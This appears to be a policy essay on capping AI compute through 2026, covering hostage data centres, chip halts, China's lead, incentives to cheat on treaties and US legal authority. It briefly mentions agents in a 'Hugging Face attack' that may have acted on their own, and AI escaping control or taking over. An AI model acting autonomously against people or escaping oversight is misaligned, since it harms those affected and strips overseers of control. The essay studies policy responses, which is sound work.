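The AI Futures Project's answer is to put each country's chips where its rival could destroy them. In the scenario, almost all American data centres are in Mongolia, within China's reach, and almost all Chinese ones are in Canada, within reach of the United States. The chips also stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the other side. A government that secretly began an intelligence explosion would lose the hardware it needed to complete it.

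For this to work, the other side has to detect the violation and destroy the chips within days, before the violator can copy its new models elsewhere or send troops to defend the sites. Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would go through with it. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking. Here the same fear would discourage the victim from enforcing the deal, since its rival would destroy the victim's data centres in return.

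China would have a further reason to hesitate. Under the plan's projections for 2040, it would have a little over half as much compute as the United States. Each country could keep some chips in storage, safe from attack, in amounts that match its holdings before the deal. Forethought calculates that if both sides destroyed everything else, China would be left with a tenth as much compute as the United States. Both governments would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy, or the violator could quickly rebuild.

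Forethought suggests that reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres automatically if they detected a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of two economies before anyone could check it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan describes the stalemate in detail but gives the parties no real procedure for making decisions.

### Limiting chips instead of methods

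Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments halt chip production and factory construction and let capability rise slowly through better software. This would leave far less unused compute that could cause a sudden jump in capability. It would also give governments more options, because they can add chips later if software progress proves too dangerous, but will be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centres. The main drawback is that progress through compute is probably safer, because developers could run large models that reason in readable text instead of smaller ones whose reasoning people cannot follow. Software is also easier than hardware to steal for a secret project.

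A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, including the factories and the lithography machines. The commenter expected rebuilding it and training advanced AI again to take 10 to 20 years, long enough to revive a failed agreement. Kokotajlo's team considers this plausibly as good as its own plan, but worries that a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter much more in a world with few other chips. The commenter replied that most chips probably fail after about five years, and that the project could not replace them.

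How long such a project would take again depends on how much compute matters to research. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips and that a country would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the rest. The simplified formula gives a similar picture, although this extrapolates it well beyond a tenfold cut. It implies that a project with 1.5% of a country's compute would progress about 26 times more slowly than one with all of it. With 5%, roughly the share of the world's chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think might remain unaccounted for, progress would be only about ten times slower.

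## Costs, rivals and legal authority

A cap that held back dangerous AI would also hold back useful AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei still wants to slow development, but he rejects a pause partly because it would delay these benefits.

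None of the advocates or critics discussed here estimates the cost of a cap in dollars, but a rough calculation in lives shows what they disagree about. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths, or 0.075% of the 8 billion people alive. Counting only people alive now, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5%, and thinks a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it, should therefore accept the delay, while someone who thinks the risk is close to zero should not.

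The delay helps only if people use it well. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

The cost also depends on which uses of compute the cap leaves unrestricted. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. Customers get 2.7 times as much compute, which should make existing models cheaper or faster. A proposal from October 2026 would go further by having chipmakers produce only inference chips for perhaps ten years. Two of its authors, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, argue in Nautilus' *There is Still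 Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that this would not crash the US economy, since existing models would keep running. The proposal would still hurt investors who bought into AI companies expecting better models, and patients waiting for a cure that today's models cannot find.

### Who gains power

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that companies with many lawyers will write the rules and then shut out everyone else, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is itself hostile to Amodei's plans. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece, adds that the outside auditors Amodei wants come largely from a movement that Anthropic's founders and investors helped to fund.

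The best evidence for this charge is sample legislation circulated by Anthropic, which Hot Air reports defined frontier models as those above 10^25 FLOP, a hundredth of what the largest models now take. At the prices used earlier, a training run of that size costs about $5.5 million in chips and electricity, which many start-ups can afford. Amodei maintains that the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a more general defence in UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He argues that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and most of them distrust the industry.

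A ceiling on training compute is less open than audits or licences to the charge that regulation favours large companies. Audits cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, but a ceiling stops the leader from getting further ahead. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a newcomer with about $55 million could match the largest legal training run. Newcomers lose this advantage if the law exempts a favoured laboratory, as Miotti's treaty would, or ties research to existing sales.

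Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but not at all about the officials who could switch it off. Government evaluators would answer Hot Air's complaint about Anthropic's friends but strengthen Le Pogam's objection. A plain compute limit again has an advantage, because an official who counts FLOP has less discretion to punish an unpopular company than one who judges whether its model is dangerous.

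### Monitoring and secrecy

Even companies that volunteer for inspection withhold information. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its November study. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised evaluators the same access as an employee, but Mowshowitz thinks they have not fully provided it, because they have intellectual property to protect. Hot Air considers it obvious that no Chinese company would let Western auditors in.

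Larsen and Dean would have companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. This would expose far less than handing over code, although the auditor would still have to look inside some jobs. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, answers the objection by arguing that no other industry sets its own limits according to its own tolerance for risk. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei uses as a model, already work inside the firms they oversee. The comparison is weaker for an individual or a university with a few dozen chips.

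### Acting before the danger is established

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes the sceptics' case, drawing on long experience of environmental alarms. Its two authors see little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face attack acted of their own volition. They accept that AI can do terrible damage without being autonomous, but expect the remedies to be more readily available and less sweeping than alarmed insiders suggest. Fist, Khan and colleagues take a middle position in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure how that automation would affect capabilities, so they look for measures worth having either way.

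The reply is that evidence may arrive too late to act on. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) extends MIRI's comparison with driving towards a cliff, adding that even a driver who knew exactly where the edge was could go over it if the brakes were weaker than expected. Westover also warns that, even before a company releases a model, thieves could steal its new algorithms and use them elsewhere.

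This argument is strong against waiting for proof, but it does not show where to set a cap, and it could be used to support almost any restriction on a poorly understood technology. The case for acting early is better when the measure is easy to reverse. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that a pause would be easy to reverse. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to "pacing", which would adjust the speed of development as conditions change, but complains that nobody has settled what it means in practice.

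### Would China take the lead?

A cap that applied only to American companies might let China take the lead in AI. According to a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, limits on compute would shrink the United States' lead considerably but probably not eliminate it.

The analysis starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by their public release. The author would add another two months, because American companies often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

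The compute figures come from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank where Fist and Khan work. IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Given how capability has grown with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimates that Chinese companies shorten this lead by 6.5 months by distilling American models without permission. It bases this estimate partly on DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, a kind of evidence the author calls useful but scarce. That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch AI's figure of seven.

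ChinaTalk's author suspects that China gains more than 6.5 months from following the United States, because distillation is only one way to follow. A company that trails by a few months can also buy training data for a tenth of the original price, copy proven methods, or steal secrets. But the author's two adjustments are hard to reconcile with IFP's figure. A true lead of nine months plus a gain of more than 6.5 months adds up to over 15 months, and compute alone explains only 13. Better American researchers might account for the difference, or one of the estimates might be off by a couple of months.

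One reason to expect the lead to shrink slowly is that each doubling of compute raises capability by the same amount. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth 3.25 months, and a company that gives up half its compute loses one doubling. The table applies this rule to deeper cuts, on the assumption that China faces no cap and always recovers half the lead by following.

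| American compute after the cut | Advantage over China | Lead from compute alone | Lead after China's gains from following |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| One half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| One quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| One tenth | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |
| One sixteenth | Equal | None | None |

The other reason is that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from, so they would slow down too. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for its domestic plan. Together these points support a moderate American cap but not a very deep one, since a tenfold cut leaves a lead of about a month. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP for Americans alone would be even worse, because China could keep training models with a hundred times as much compute. MIRI proposes that ceiling only as part of an agreement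 that includes China.

American companies have also begun to block distillation. ChinaTalk cites Anthropic's claim that new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, China should fall further behind, which would give the United States more room for a cap. But China's pace would then depend less on what American companies do. Some distillation may well get past the defences. Resellers offer access to Claude through overseas proxies, and a model's code and actions, the outputs that matter most for training a model to program, remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

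Other estimates of the compute gap are smaller. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold advantage, which equals a lead of about 11 months under the same rule. It puts the cost of the safety rules then under discussion at 1 to 2%, but those rules were far milder than a cap. An older forecast by the AI Futures Project is a more serious challenge. In that forecast, China pools two-thirds of its chips in one national project with 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. An advantage of 1.5 to 2 times equals a lead of only two or three months, and halving American compute would erase it. The forecast assumed that export controls would be weakly enforced and that China would begin pooling chips in 2026. IFP's figure compares separate companies, so it could overstate the lead America would keep if Beijing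 combined Chinese companies' chips.

Test scores also suggest a narrower gap. According to Hot Air, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published a model on 4 November 2026 that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. Astra had appeared about two months earlier. A single index is weak evidence, and it excludes the stronger models that American companies have not released.

A government that wanted a domestic cap could protect the lead by also limiting China's compute. Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls and curbs on distillation could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei backs three bills for this purpose, including the Chip Security Act. Anthropic would profit from these measures because it sells models that compete with Chinese ones, but the table supports them regardless, since doubling the compute advantage offsets one halving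 of compute at home.

### What a state gains by cheating

An agreement with China would remove the need to cap American companies alone, but each side would have a reason to cheat, because a state that secretly kept training could gain a military and economic lead over those that had stopped.

Suppose success is worth G to the cheating state, discovery leads to sanctions that cost it S, and the chance of discovery before it succeeds is p. Cheating pays if

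(1 − p) × G > p × S

If the loss from sanctions equals the gain from successful cheating, cheating brings an expected loss once p exceeds 50%. If the loss is four times the gain, the threshold falls to 20%.

Export controls slow a secret project, which gives inspectors more time to find it. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding the project each month, the chance of discovery over twelve months is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%, so with S equal to G the project is just worth the risk. If the state can get only half as many chips and the project takes two years, the chance rises to 71% and the project is no longer worth the risk. Inspections and export controls therefore strengthen each other, and both make a given threat of sanctions a stronger deterrent.

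The calculation fails if G is enormous. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance would risk almost any sanction, so the other parties would have to stop the project physically. One that expects it to escape control would see no gain in building it, even in secret. The prospects for an agreement thus depend heavily on which of these views governments hold. Beijing has given mixed signals. Hot Air notes that China's AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, but when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

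MIRI's draft agreement provides for both sanctions and force. Members would normally start with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If these failed or there was no time for them, a member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the hardware by military action. Members could use these measures even against countries that had never joined. The draft limits such action to stopping the project, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

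The promise not to retaliate is the weak point when the violator is a nuclear power, because a state that has already broken the agreement's main rule may break that promise too. The threat is more believable against a smaller country, or a company operating without its government's support. Sanctions may also be too slow, since they take months to hurt and a hidden site of 10,000 H100s could exceed MIRI's ceiling in three days.

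### What American agencies could require now

The US Commerce Department can restrict chip exports, and it has already stretched its powers to cover models. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. They limited who could use a model but did not limit how much compute a company could use to train one.

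Agencies could probably also bring back compulsory reports on large training runs, which President Biden's 2023 order required under the Defense Production Act. The legal authority for a cap on domestic training is less certain. A commenter on the AI Futures Project blog points out that no statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The comment has no legal authority, but the commenter identifies the two statutes a president would be most likely to try.

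The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions in response to a foreign threat. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held six to three that the act does not authorise peacetime tariffs. According to the comment, the Court counted against the tariffs the fact that no earlier president had used the act that way. Nobody has used any of these statutes to slow a technology either. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. A president could argue that slowing dangerous AI serves that end, but the act exists to get supplies to the military, and an order to leave chips idle would invite a lawsuit.

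Only Congress could give a FLOP ceiling or a compute allotment a secure legal basis, along with inspectors, penalties and a budget. A formal treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find improvised "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. The June episode supports at least the scholars' point about stability.

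### Two plans before Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describe the bill. Amodei published his outline on 30 November, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises its five principles.

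| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Bill | Principles for a future bill |
| Permanent ban | AI that exceeds human cognition or could destroy or disempower humanity | None |
| Immediate effect | Pause on the most advanced AI until a new federal department issues rules | No pause; a waiting period before new models help to build others |
| Power to block a model | Department must approve plans before development and again before deployment | Agency may block training or release if safeguards don't match capability |
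| Limit on compute | None in either account | An option, but Amodei prefers blocking |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for some violations | No specific penalties |

Both plans define what they forbid by what a model can do, which is hard to test, and neither caps compute. Amodei comes closer, since UA.News reports that his fifth principle includes considering limits on the compute that companies use to expand capabilities. The Sanders-Casar pause might work like a very low compute cap, depending on how regulators define advanced systems. The bill would also ban models with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons. Read literally, that ban could cover models already on sale.

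Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but does not believe Anthropic will fight for them. He notes in Common Dreams that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, a draft from October. It would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed imminent catastrophic harm. In his essay, Amodei takes the opposite position on both points. UA.News reports that one of the company's top lobbyists has promised to revise the draft.

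### The administration's position

As of December 2026, President Trump opposes any legal limit on the pace of AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that he rejected a "globalist scheme to control" the technology, and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, responded to Amodei's first essay by saying that a man who truly believed frontier AI could end humanity should not be running Anthropic.

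The administration has accepted some milder measures. Amodei credits it with a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents and an accord with leading companies that encourages steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposes. The accord is voluntary and includes no cap or similar limit. June's export-control order shows that officials will intervene against a particular model when they think national security requires it, even while the president rejects general rules.

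Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) writes that they could push an AI bill through but may find little support in the White House. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so a federal cap would need many Republican votes or a change of mind by the president.
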